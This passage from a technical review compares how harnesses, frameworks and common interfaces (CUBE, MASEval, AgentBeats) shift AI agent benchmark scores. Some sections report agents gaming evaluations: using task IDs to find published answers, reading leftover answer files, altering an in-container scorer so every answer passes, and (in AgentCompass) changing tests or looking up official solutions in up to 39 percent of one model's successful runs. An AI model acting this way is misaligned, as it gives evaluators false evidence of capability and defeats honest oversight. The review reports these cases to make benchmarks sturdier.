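A simpler solution would be to use fewer benchmarks. With five, the numbers fall to 30 and 11. Shi and colleagues provide some support for this. From 54 benchmarks, they could choose 12 so that each of the others ranked the tested systems much like at least one of the 12 (rank correlation of at least 0.7). But those systems were eight models, each in two harnesses, so the result doesn't show that those 12 would be enough to compare multi-agent frameworks. Lacoste and colleagues also object that developers would tailor their agents to a small fixed set.

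### What two ports cost

Emde and colleagues measured how much code a common library can save by rebuilding two benchmarks in MASEval. They chose τ²-bench, which simulates customers, and ConVerse, which tests whether an agent resists attacks by another agent during a conversation. The "definition" is the code for the tasks, environment and scorer, and the "interface" is the code that connects these parts and starts a run.

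| Benchmark | Part | Original lines | Lines in MASEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Definition | 6,822 | 3,450 | −49.4% |
| | Interface | 1,982 | 343 | −82.7% |
| | Total | 8,804 | 3,793 | −56.9% |
| ConVerse | Definition | 1,320 | 1,283 | −2.8% |
| | Interface | 778 | 71 | −90.9% |
| | Total | 2,098 | 1,354 | −35.5% |

The interface shrank in both cases because MASEval already has code for starting runs and collecting traces. The definitions shrank much more in τ²-bench, where the original version mixed code for running the conversation into the definitions of its parts. Removing that code accounts for 3,372 of the 5,011 lines saved, about two thirds. ConVerse already kept the two separate, so its definition lost only 37 lines.

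The smaller saving is therefore a sign of ConVerse's better design. Its tasks, environment and scorer were already close to a form that other software could use, and no library could remove the need for them.

These figures come from MASEval's developers, who had an interest in showing a large reduction. The counts cover only two benchmarks and leave out data and prompt templates. Fewer lines don't necessarily mean less work, since a developer has to understand the 8,804 original lines before replacing them with 3,793. The comparison is also little guide to how hard it is to connect a new framework, which may need a lot of adapter code if it handles memory or parallel work unusually.

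### SAGE builds its own test

Some developers avoid porting by writing a new benchmark. OPACA is a multi-agent framework in which agents run in containers and offer actions, such as booking a desk, to other software. In *SAGE*, Strehlow, Küster and colleagues (2026) added a chat interface that lets language models use these actions. To test it, they needed services that ran as OPACA containers. Few were publicly available, and those weren't suitable for evaluation, partly because their actions took varying amounts of time, so they wrote their own benchmark.

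They therefore built three containers with 15 OPACA agents and 102 actions for a smart office, a warehouse and a music player. They also wrote the requests, expected answers and expected tool calls, and had an LLM judge rate the replies from 1 to 5.

Four ways of organizing the language model then took the test with GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Rating, one tool needed | Rating, several tools needed | Tokens used |
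|---|---|---|---|
| One model, tool calls written as text | 4.52 | 3.81 | 3.48 million |
| One model, native tool calling | 4.68 | 4.20 | 3.12 million |
| One model call to choose tools, another to evaluate | 4.72 | 4.00 | 3.04 million |
| An orchestrator with a group of three for each OPACA agent | 4.16 | 3.71 | 2.56 million |

This test usefully compares four designs on the same services. The largest team used the fewest tokens and got the lowest ratings. But no other framework has a score on this test, so a reader can't tell whether SAGE's best rating of 4.72 is impressive or whether a framework such as LangGraph would score higher.

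The test may also be unfair to the orchestrator, which Strehlow and colleagues designed for environments with very many tools, partly because of OpenAI's limit of 128 tools. All 102 actions in the test fit within that limit, so the simpler methods never faced the problem that the orchestrator was meant to solve. A larger outside benchmark might have revealed this problem, but someone would have had to rebuild its tools as OPACA actions.

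The containers and results are public, and OPACA describes its actions in a standard format, so another team could connect its own agents to them. The team would still have to use OPACA's runtime and its list of expected tool calls. One of the measures also counts any extra call as an error, so it would penalize an agent that checks results, as happens in MCPEval.

### One name, several tests

A port that runs correctly can still be a different test from the original. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) points out that two papers can name the same environment but differ in the software that produced the actions, how they recorded or replayed the run, the system that served the model, or the version of the environment. It therefore identifies a run by its exact task description, the software that acted, the operating conditions and the release,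 rather than by the environment's name alone.

Their experiment with WebArena Verified, a checked version of WebArena, shows that operating conditions can reverse a result. They compared two programs for managing many runs at once. Program A discards invalid or outdated runs, and program B adjusts the number of simultaneous runs when a queue builds up at the scorer. The score measures how much reward the system earned over time:

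| Conditions | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Moderate load | 0.035 | 0.045 |

Program A did better than program B under normal conditions but worse under load. The ranking reversed in all 12 combinations of model-serving software, random seed and budget that allowed a comparison. Zhong and colleagues tested only two programs in one environment, so this doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But if a paper reported only "WebArena Verified", readers couldn't tell which result to expect.

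Replaying recorded web pages changes the conditions even more. In the same suite, a live WebArena Verified run took about 7,038 milliseconds on average, while a replay took 6.45 milliseconds. Replay makes a test easier to repeat, but it leaves almost no waiting time for a framework whose agents can do other work while a page loads.

Shi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts, tool settings, container images or scoring scripts can shift a score by several points. They therefore run the same agent and model on the original and the port, three times each by default, and compare the averages using the standard error

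SE = s / √k

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of runs. Suppose the original gives 60, 62 and 64 percent and the port gives 58, 60 and 62. In both cases s = 2, so SE = 2/√3 ≈ 1.15. The averages with their errors are 62 ± 1.15 and 60 ± 1.15, and these ranges overlap. The port could pass even if it were really two points harder, which may be as large as the difference between two frameworks.

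Some changes are deliberate. Shi and colleagues made 11 corrections to the scorer of SpreadsheetBench and 11 to that of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, which make the scores more accurate but harder to compare with older ones. Their version of Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, lets agents write programs to find the answers, and scores are much higher than when a model answers directly. This is a reasonable test of an agent, but it no longer measures the same ability.

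Moving the agents instead of the environment also causes problems. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of AI research agents, moved six of them into one shared framework and acknowledges that removing some of their modules may understate what the complete agents can do. Shi and colleagues found some agents so closely tied to their benchmarks that they couldn't move them cleanly. In those cases, they published one version of the benchmark with the original agent and another for outside agents.

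### The case for keeping things together

Tight integration has advantages, the simplest of which is speed. If the agent and the environment run in the same program, the software doesn't have to package every observation and send it to another process. The time saved hardly matters when a model takes ten seconds to choose each action, but it can matter in training, where a system takes a very large number of short steps. Lacoste and colleagues therefore let CUBE environments run either in the same process as the agent or in a separate one.

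Realistic environments often require shared or heavy infrastructure. WebArena's sites form a small internet, and OSWorld's desktop runs real applications. Splitting either into small independent pieces would make it easier to host but less realistic.

Exact scoring also benefits from a controlled environment. AlgoTune, which measures how much an agent speeds up a program, gives every solution the same number of processors and amount of memory, and times it repeatedly on 100 test cases. If each team used its own computer, the scores would partly reflect differences in hardware.

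The most serious argument is that agents can cheat. Shi and colleagues found three common weaknesses while building their adapters. An agent with internet access may use a task's identifier to find the published answers. It may read answer files left in its container. If the scorer runs in the same container, the agent can also change the scorer's software so that every answer passes. Checking that the reference solution passes doesn't reveal these weaknesses, because it passes whether or not they exist.

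A port can open such a gap by accident. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has a tool that tests the agent's work as a user would. The original benchmark keeps this tool separate from the agent. Harbor had no equivalent way to separate them, so the port runs the tool in the agent's own part of the system, with the test files unpacked. An agent has far fewer chances to find such files in a benchmark that accepts only one action at a time from a fixed list than in one that gives it a shell.

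But a benchmark can prevent cheating without controlling how the agents organize themselves. In Harbor's version of KUMO, a set of deduction games, agents submit each action to a separate service. The service rejects further actions once the agents use up their budget, and the answers stay in container images that the agents can't open. A team of LangGraph agents could keep its own schedule, messages and memory and still play under the same rules as a single model.

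## How much the framework changes the score

If LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI gave nearly the same results with the same model, it would hardly matter that most benchmarks don't accommodate them. Several groups of researchers have tested this by keeping the model and the tasks fixed and changing the software around the model. Some swapped whole frameworks, some changed a single setting, and some changed only the network through which the agents communicate. Some of these changes made no difference, while others moved a score by more than 30 percentage points.

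### Three frameworks and three models

In the most direct test, Emde and colleagues built the same teams of agents in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and ran each team with Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, three models of similar price and speed. They took tasks from two domains each of MACS, MultiAgentBench and ConVerse, which tests resistance to an attacking agent. They kept the tools, topology and limits the same throughout, and always used Gemini 3.0 Flash for the judges, the simulated environment and the attackers.

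These are the scores on the MACS travel tasks, out of 100, with partial credit:

| | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex | Range across frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.0 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 60.8 | 71.0 | 11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Range across models | 30.6 | 25.0 | 15.2 | |

With Haiku, the scores for smolagents and LlamaIndex differed by 30.9 points. On these tasks, the average range was 17.7 points across frameworks and 23.6 across models, so the model mattered somewhat more. Over all six domains, the average ranges were 12.4 points for frameworks and 14.2 for models, and the framework mattered more in two domains. Emde and colleagues conclude that, among models of similar capability, the framework matters about as much as the model.

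No framework was best with every model. In ConVerse's travel-planning tasks, an agent using Gemini resisted 93.8 percent of attacks in LlamaIndex but only 60.0 percent in LangGraph. With Haiku, LangGraph was the safest of the three, at 95.8 percent. A developer who used Gemini's results to choose a framework for Haiku would have rejected the safest framework.

The traces show that GPT-5-mini and smolagents can combine badly. smolagents requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by asking the simulated customer one clarifying question after another. The tasks allow five questions, after which the tool returns a maximum-turns error. GPT-5-mini misread the error, rephrased its question and tried again, up to 23 times. It often used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. The loop seems to have raised costs more than it hurt accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored only one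 point lower with smolagents than with LangGraph on the travel tasks, and it got its best score on the mortgage tasks with smolagents.

Chance probably accounts for part of both averages. The models ran at temperature 1, a setting that lets the same system answer differently each time, and Emde and colleagues give neither a number of repeats nor error margins for the scores. A range can't be negative, so random variation always makes it larger. If three frameworks were equally good and each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of s, following a normal distribution, the expected range would be

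3s / √π ≈ 1.69s

If s is 4 points, the highest and lowest scores among three equally good frameworks would differ by about 6.8 points on average. Random variation of this size is plausible because MACS has only 30 scenarios per domain. It would rarely produce a gap of 30.9 points, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps.

The frameworks also kept their default system prompts, error messages and ways of presenting tools. This is the right test for a developer who will use the defaults, but it doesn't show that LangGraph's scheduling or memory caused any of the differences. A developer who rewrote the prompts might remove many of them. Testing three similar models also made the framework look more important relative to the model. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding a much stronger model, such as GPT-5 Pro, would probably increase the differences between models.

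### From "What is 2+2?" to networks of agents

Orogat and colleagues go further and claim that a multi-agent system's behavior depends mainly on the framework's architecture rather than on model quality alone. Their suite, MAFBench, tests one aspect of a framework at a time.

In the overhead test, GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 2+2?" 50 times directly and 50 times through each of seven frameworks. The fastest framework took 1.3 times as long as a direct request, and the slowest, Concordia, took 117 times as long. LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAgents were the fastest three, with similar times, followed by CrewAI, Agno and OpenAI's framework. Concordia is slow because it turns even this question into a story, in which the Game Master describes a scene, the agent says what it does, and the Game Master narrates the outcome. The factor of 117 is therefore little help in choosing between LangGraph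 and CrewAI. Overhead also looks largest on a question this simple, because half a second of extra work is a lot for an answer that takes one second but hardly noticeable for one that takes a minute.

The memory tests used GPT-OSS-20B throughout. Agents read long texts and then had to recall facts, learn from examples, understand whole documents and replace outdated information. These are the average scores, out of 100:

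| Framework | How it remembers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Searches stored text | 23.8 |
| LangGraph | Searches stored text and keeps 50 to 8,192 recent tokens | 12.8 to 23.3 |
| OpenAI's framework | Keeps 50 to 8,192 recent tokens | 6.1 to 20.6 |
| CrewAI | Searches stored text | 13.5 |
| Agno | Keeps recent text | 12.5 |

The lowest score, 6.1, came from OpenAI's framework when it could keep only 50 tokens of recent text, about a sentence or two. With 8,192 tokens it scored 20.6, so one setting can matter more than the choice between two frameworks. The gap between CrewAI and the first version of LangGraph is better evidence of a difference between frameworks, because both search stored text. No set-up was best at everything. LangGraph understood whole documents best when it only searched, but it recalled facts and learned from examples best when it also kept some recent text.

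To test planning, Orogat and colleagues gave seven models three sets of questions and compared answering directly, writing a plan in CrewAI's required format, and writing a plan freely. On 100 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 80 percent directly, 48 percent with CrewAI's format and 76 percent with a free plan. Nearly half of its attempts in CrewAI's format failed because the reply broke the format. Malformed replies also ended many runs in *AgentBench*.

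Orogat and colleagues therefore recommend free-form planning. The format clearly hurt several of the small models, but it can't fully explain the lower scores, since GPT-4.1 fell from 86 to 60 percent on the same problems with no formatting failures. Free-form plans also lowered the score in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, although in three of those the loss was one point or less.

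The planning results also show how much the model matters. Without a plan, the seven models solved between 9 and 86 percent of the mathematics problems, a much larger difference than any change in planning caused. Planning was the only aspect that Orogat and colleagues tested with several models, so their other experiments can't show that architecture matters more than the model.

Another experiment tested role descriptions like those in CrewAI. GPT-4o-mini had to write programs that sort data into categories, such as Yelp reviews by their number of stars. On the Yelp task, its programs scored 41.9 out of 100 whether or not it was told that it was a data scientist. Detailed instructions on how an expert would proceed, which a developer can write in any framework, raised the score to 96.0 without a job title and 100.0 with one.

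Success fell from above 90 percent to below 30 percent in the coordination experiment, one of the paper's most striking results, but the experiment did not compare running frameworks. Orogat and colleagues took the networks from AgentsNet and rewrote them as chains, hierarchies and stars to imitate how role-based frameworks and Concordia connect their agents. The imitation of Concordia is especially loose because it lets every agent message every other, which Concordia doesn't allow.

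The results are still useful for choosing a topology. With 100 agents, a network with a few highly connected hubs had a success rate of 0.68 on the task of forming pairs, while one that connected only nearby agents scored 0. For agreeing on a single value, only the network that connected everyone worked consistently, and it needed three rounds at every network size tested. But LangGraph lets developers design many topologies, so these results don't favor a particular framework.

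### Swapping the harness around coding and web agents

Other comparisons use harnesses for single agents. They say less about teamwork, but they cover more models. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCompass*, ran seven models on two sets of programming problems with both Mini-SWE-agent, a small command-line harness, and OpenHands, a larger platform for coding agents. The scores, published in July 2026, are averages of three runs. Here are five of the models:

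| Model | SWE-bench Pro, Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro, OpenHands | SWE-bench Multilingual, Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Multilingual, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 50.0 | 41.8 | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 63.0 |

On SWE-bench Pro, changing the harness moved a model's score up or down by an average of 4.6 points across seven models. With Mini-SWE-agent, the average difference between any two of those models was about 16 points. The model therefore mattered much more than the harness, unlike in Emde and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because Emde and colleagues chose three similar models, while these seven differ widely. The harness can still change which of two similar models scores higher.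 For example, DeepSeek-V4-pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.7 points with Mini-SWE-agent but lost to it by 3.9 points with OpenHands.

*AgentCompass* also compares its scores with those published by developers or official leaderboards. GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its published result on SWE-bench Pro when it used OpenHands, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its published result on DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions. Where two published results existed, the comparison used the closer one, so these figures, if anything, understate the disagreement.

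The gaps reflect more than the choice of harness. Harness versions and benchmark-specific adjustments may also differ, and the team ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form. Shortcuts may also have raised some scores. In a separate analysis of successful runs on SWE-bench Pro with Mini-SWE-agent, the team found suspicious behavior, such as changing tests or looking up the official solution, in 39 percent of GLM-5.2's runs and 10 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. The analysis flagged such actions whether or not they led to the correct answer.

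*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared harnesses on a larger scale, using 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Costs varied even more than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to show how much the harness matters, but the two systems also used different models, so the harness may not be the main reason for the difference in cost.

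They also compared harnesses built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose harness built in smolagents. The specialized harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A developer could presumably build a specialized agent in smolagents too, so these differences reflect the agent's design more than the framework.

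Some differences between harnesses turned out to be mistakes. One of the harnesses supplied with τ-bench included real tasks from the benchmark among its worked examples, which gave it an unfair advantage. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the results. In AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, agents are supposed to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness required them to record this in a separate field. Some models therefore wrote an explanation where the answer should have been blank, which lowered their scores. Fixing errors like these can change a score considerably without making the agent more capable.

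### Separating the model from the harness

A model may score well because of its own ability, an easy set of tasks, or a harness that happens to suit it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences with generalizability theory, a statistical method long used for educational tests. A student's exam result depends partly on ability and partly on which questions and examiners the student got. The method estimates how well the ranking of students would hold up with different questions and examiners. The paper treats models as the students, tasks as the questions and harnesses as the examiners.

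If every model attempts the same t tasks in the same h harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_e/(t × h))

Each V is a variance, a measure of how much results vary for one reason:

- V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses.
- V_MT is the variance that arises because some models are better at particular tasks.
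- V_MH is the variance that arises because some models suit particular harnesses.
- V_e is everything else, including chance.

The formula leaves out any effect a harness has on all models equally, because that effect doesn't change their order. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the square of the correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would get over an unlimited number of similar tasks and harnesses.

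Suppose V_M = 1, V_MH = 0.5, V_MT = 1 and V_e = 3.29. The first three values are only for illustration. The fourth is π²/3, which comes from the standard statistical model for results that are either success or failure. With 50 tasks and 2 harnesses, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.303 ≈ 0.77

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain t. Even with infinitely many tasks, the 0.5/2 term would remain, and the reliability would be 1/1.25 = 0.80. Using 5 harnesses instead of 2 with the same 50 tasks would raise the reliability to 0.88. With a single harness, as in most of the benchmarks described above, 50 tasks would give a reliability of only 0.63.

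The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete systems, each consisting of one model in one harness. Differences between harnesses, and between good and bad pairings, are then part of what the benchmark should measure. If V_H is the variance between harnesses and V_HT the variance from harnesses that suit particular tasks, the formula becomes

reliability = (V_M + V_H + V_MH) / (V_M + V_H + V_MH + (V_MT + V_HT + V_e)/t)

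If V_H = 0.5, V_HT = 1 and the other values stay the same, 50 tasks give 2 / (2 + 5.29/50) ≈ 0.95. The same results can therefore rank systems very reliably but models much less reliably.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models and 13 harnesses. They counted the same model with a different amount of reasoning as a separate model. These are six of the nine benchmarks:

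| Benchmark | Ranking models | Ranking models, endless tasks | Ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Across all nine, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097. The low value for Online Mind2Web makes sense, since Claude models did better in one of its harnesses and OpenAI models did better in the other.

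When Hardy and colleagues combined the benchmarks, they found that persistent differences between harnesses were about as large as those between models, though the estimate for harnesses is very uncertain. This roughly agrees with Emde and colleagues' result. The choice of harness also seemed to have more effect than the choice of model on which tasks an agent solved, with a probability of 84 percent. Two harnesses with the same average score may therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

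Most of these estimates rest on little evidence about harnesses, because each benchmark had only two or three, and 11 of the 13 harnesses were each used in only one benchmark. The τ-bench harnesses still included the one with leaked tasks, so the τ-bench results may partly reflect the leak. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because a benchmark that easily separates weak models from strong ones may fail to separate several strong ones. A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee that the benchmark measures anything useful or that the scores would stay the same. Hardy and colleagues found the scores much less reliable than the rankings.

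### Fix the harness or vary it?

Evaluators have good reasons to keep the harness fixed. If one laboratory tests its model in a carefully tuned harness and another uses a simple loop, the difference between their scores doesn't show which model is better. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had earlier results for at least four of the models in the same harness. A shared harness also keeps costs down and makes it easier to compare new models with old ones.

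But a fixed harness can favor some models. If everyone had used Browser-Use for Online Mind2Web, Claude models would have had an advantage, and the ranking would not have shown it. Developers also learn nothing about their own software from a fixed harness. Emde and colleagues argue that researchers should test the whole system, because that is what developers build and users depend on. The disadvantages are that there are many combinations to test, since ten models in six frameworks make 60 systems, and that a system's score doesn't show whether the model or the framework is responsible for it.

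Hardy and colleagues suggest first deciding what the result is supposed to show. A difference that counts as error for one claim can be the subject of another.

| Claim | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B in this harness | Tasks and harness | Model |
| Model A is generally better than model B | Tasks, and the set of harnesses for both models | Model and harness |
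| System X is better than system Y for this job | Tasks, and any simulated customers or judges | The whole system |
| Framework F is better than framework G for this design | Tasks, roles, tools, and the set of models for both frameworks | Framework and model |

Only the first claim needs a single fixed harness. The third is the easiest to test reliably, but the result applies only to the exact systems tested. If a LangGraph team with one model beats a CrewAI team with another, the developer learns which team to use but not which framework is better.

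Choosing a framework is the reverse of ranking models. The frameworks take the place of the students, and the models become the examiners. With m models, the formula is

reliability = V_H / (V_H + V_HT/t + V_MH/m + V_e/(t × m))

With the same illustrative values and 50 tasks, testing the frameworks with one model gives a reliability of 0.46, and testing them with three gives 0.71. Orogat and colleagues' memory scores come from one model, which is a reason to be cautious about them. Hardy and colleagues used the leaderboard data to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks harnesses. Their average estimates range from 0.43 for Online Mind2Web to 0.88 for ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. These estimates are rough because there are so few harnesses per benchmark.

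A developer deciding between LangGraph and CrewAI for the three-agent returns desk could build the same team in both, run it with several models and repeat every task. The first round would use each framework's default prompts and error messages, and the second would use the same ones in both. If a gap between the frameworks' scores disappeared in the second round, it came from defaults that the developer can copy into either framework. If it remained, the developer could next check scheduling, memory and the handling of failed tool calls.

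## Common interfaces between benchmarks and agents

To repeat the comparison of LangGraph and CrewAI on many benchmarks, a developer needs a standard way to connect frameworks to each benchmark. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) pointed out early on that this is difficult because evaluation scripts rely on assumptions about agent design that don't hold for every agent. According to the paper, benchmark developers are mainly responsible for fixing this.

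Several groups have since proposed common interfaces, but they put the boundary between benchmark and agent in different places. CUBE standardizes the environment so every agent system can call it the same way. MASEval wraps the agent system in a small adapter. AgentBeats turns the benchmark into an agent too, and the two sides communicate through A2A and MCP.

Suppose three LangGraph agents have to fix a bug in a Python project. The planner reads the code and gives instructions, the worker edits the files, and the checker tests the result but may not edit anything. The planner also sends the checker a private list of unusual inputs to try, so the worker can't write a repair that handles only those inputs. Afterwards, hidden tests check whether the repair works.

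### CUBE standardizes the environment

MCP already lets an agent discover and call tools. CUBE adds the Gym-style operations that a benchmark needs to start and score a task. One of the benchmarks available in this form is Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. According to Lacoste, in *Terminal-Bench 2*, each task provides a Linux shell with a project already loaded, and a test suite that the agent never sees checks the result. For the bug, the calls would come in this order:

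1. The developer installs the benchmark's package and starts it, specifying the network ports it may use and any replacement tools.
2. `cube/info` returns the version and hardware requirements, and `cube/tasks` lists the tasks.
3. `cube/spawn` starts the chosen task and returns a web address for this run. It accepts a random seed, for benchmarks whose starting conditions vary.
4. `cube/reset` puts the project in its starting state and returns the first observation.
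5. `tools/list` tells the team which tools it has, here a shell, and `resources/read` can supply the task description.
6. `tools/call` sends a tool's name and arguments, such as a command to run. It returns the output and reports whether there was an error.
7. `cube/evaluate` returns the current observation, a reward, and whether the task has ended.
8. `cube/close` cleans up after the task, and `cube/shutdown` stops the benchmark after the last one.

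The team makes the calls in steps 5 and 6, and the harness makes the rest. A tool call doesn't block other work, so the planner can keep reading the code while a command takes a minute to run. For agents built around the Gym interface, `cube/step` carries out an action and evaluates it in a single call.

CUBE also simplifies hosting. A benchmark specifies what it needs, such as a container or a virtual machine, and the operator's software provides it on a laptop, in the cloud or on a computing cluster. Every package must include a few test tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, so a developer can check an installation without paying for a language model.

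Another call, `cube/privileged_info`, gives an LLM judge information such as the correct answer or the scorer's code to help it explain failures. The harness must keep this information from the team.

CUBE has made slow progress towards adoption. Lacoste and colleagues counted nine compatible benchmarks in March 2026 and hoped to reach a critical mass by the end of the year. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, now runs the project. Its announcement, *CUBE: Wrapping Benchmarks Once, Unlocking Agentic AI for Everyone*, counts ten and describes the connections to major evaluation platforms as still in development. In June, CUBE was still an alpha version, and the AI Alliance's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments* warned that the software's interfaces might change.

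At that time, CUBE's registry listed OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified as "degraded". According to the AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry*, a benchmark gets this status if it fails a large test on cloud machines. But according to the entries for OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2, this test hadn't run yet, so the cause of their status is unclear. Users can also submit their results to the registry. Terminal-Bench 2 had two submissions, and the other two benchmarks had none.

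### MASEval wraps the agent system

A MASEval adapter needs only two methods: `_run_agent()`, which runs the agent system on a task, and `get_messages()`, which returns the messages it produced. Emde and colleagues kept the adapter this small because agent systems can be Python libraries, command-line programs or remote services, and any further requirement would exclude some of them.

To test the bug-fixing team, a developer would write set-up code that creates the tools, the three agents and a copy of the project. This code could give the editing tool only to the worker. MASEval would then run the team, collect the traces, calculate the score and save a report. Because the scorer receives the complete traces, it could also verify that the checker tried the planner's unusual inputs before approving the repair.

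A developer using MASEval has to decide what counts as one agent. If one adapter contains the whole LangGraph graph, LangGraph controls the order in which the agents act, but `get_messages()` may return a single record that mixes their messages. If each agent has its own adapter, MASEval gets a separate history for each, but its `run_agents()` method has to set the order. Developers can rewrite that method, but then they are rebuilding the graph outside LangGraph.

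Developers could probably work around this by running the graph as one unit and registering the three agents separately, since MASEval allows extra components to be registered for tracing. The adapter would then have to sort LangGraph's messages by agent.

MASEval also separates the agent's errors, which count against its score, from faults in the environment or the simulated user, which don't. This could prevent the mistake in τ-bench, where malformed tool calls were left out of the average, but only if the benchmark's author assigns each error to the right category.

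Emde and colleagues presented the library at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They designed it for any framework, but the ready-made adapters cover only smolagents, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and CAMEL. A team of agents built in AutoGen or CrewAI needs a new adapter, which may require much more than two short methods if the framework handles memory or parallel work in an unusual way. The largest team Emde and colleagues tested had five agents.

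### AgentBeats turns the benchmark into an agent

In AgentBeats, a judge agent sets the task, provides or observes the environment, and scores the result. It doesn't have to use an LLM for scoring. To grade a bug fix, for example, it could run hidden tests.

AgentBeats explains the process with a debate between two agents:

1. The judge agent receives a request that lists a network address for each role, along with any settings.
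2. It contacts the debaters through A2A and asks them to argue in turn.
3. It publishes each argument as a progress update.
4. A language model rates both sides, and the judge agent returns the result.

In the sample result from AgentBeats, the side in favor gets 0.8 for emotional appeal, 0.9 for clarity, 0.9 for the arrangement of its arguments and 1.0 for relevance, a total of 3.6. The other side gets 0.7 for emotional appeal and the same scores for everything else, so it loses with 3.5.

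For the bug, the judge agent could give the team access to the project through MCP and wait for the team to finish, or it could send the team a link to the code and receive a proposed change in return. With the second option, the team would do all its work on its own computers with its usual software, which is close to how a company would use it. AgentBeats criticizes existing benchmarks because developers often have to change an agent so much for the test that it no longer matches the one they use in practice.

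The strongest evidence that this interface is practical comes from a five-month open competition. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition attracted 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. Many developers were evidently able to use the interface, although these numbers don't show how good the judge agents' assessments were.

Existing benchmarks can also be ported to AgentBeats. RDI Foundation's *tau2-agentbeats* is a version of τ²-bench in which the judge agent runs the customer-service tasks. GPT-4o-mini simulates the customer by default. The developer can choose another model, but the resulting scores are then not comparable with others.

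### What happens to the team

AgentBeats lets the three agents enter either under one shared network address, so that they look like a single agent from outside, or under separate addresses.

| | CUBE | MASEval | AgentBeats, one address | AgentBeats, three addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Possible, but CUBE doesn't record them | Possible, with a separate history for each agent | Possible, but the judge agent can't see them | Depend on the judge agent's rules |
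| Simultaneous action | Possible if the benchmark supports it | Possible inside the graph | Possible inside the team | The judge agent has to allow it |
| Separate tools | The team's own software has to enforce them | The set-up code assigns them | The team's own software has to enforce them | The judge agent can assign them |
| Costs per agent | Only in the framework's own logs | Only if the adapter adds them | Only if the team reports them | Only if each agent reports them |

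CUBE can't keep the checker from editing files because its tool requests don't identify the agent making them. `tools/list` takes no arguments, and `tools/call` takes only the tool's name and arguments. The developer could replace the shell with separate tools for reading and editing when the benchmark starts, but all three agents would still have access to both. The LangGraph adapter would have to hide the editing tool from the checker.

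Support for simultaneous action is also less certain than CUBE's design suggests. Lacoste and colleagues write that several agents can work on the same task at once, but they leave each benchmark to coordinate changes and turns "as needed". In June, the registry listed Terminal-Bench 2 and OSWorld as supporting neither multiple agents nor asynchronous actions. In *OSWorld*, Sareen, Jaiswal and Lacoste also limit that benchmark to one task at a time.

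If each of the three agents has its own address in AgentBeats, the private list of inputs becomes a problem. The judge agent receives the addresses in the request and, in the debate, passes on every message. A judge agent for the bug could send the list only to the checker, but its author would have to anticipate the need for private messages. The judge agent would also decide when each of the three agents acts, so the test would no longer cover LangGraph's scheduling. Using a single address for the team avoids both problems but hides the team's internal work unless the team publishes updates.

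None of the interfaces guarantees a record of each agent's costs. MASEval counts tokens for its own simulated users and judges, but the agents call their models through the framework. In AgentBeats, participants use their own accounts with model providers. The judge agent can include any measure in its results, so it could request token counts, but it could not verify them.

### Harbor, AgentCompass and the other platforms

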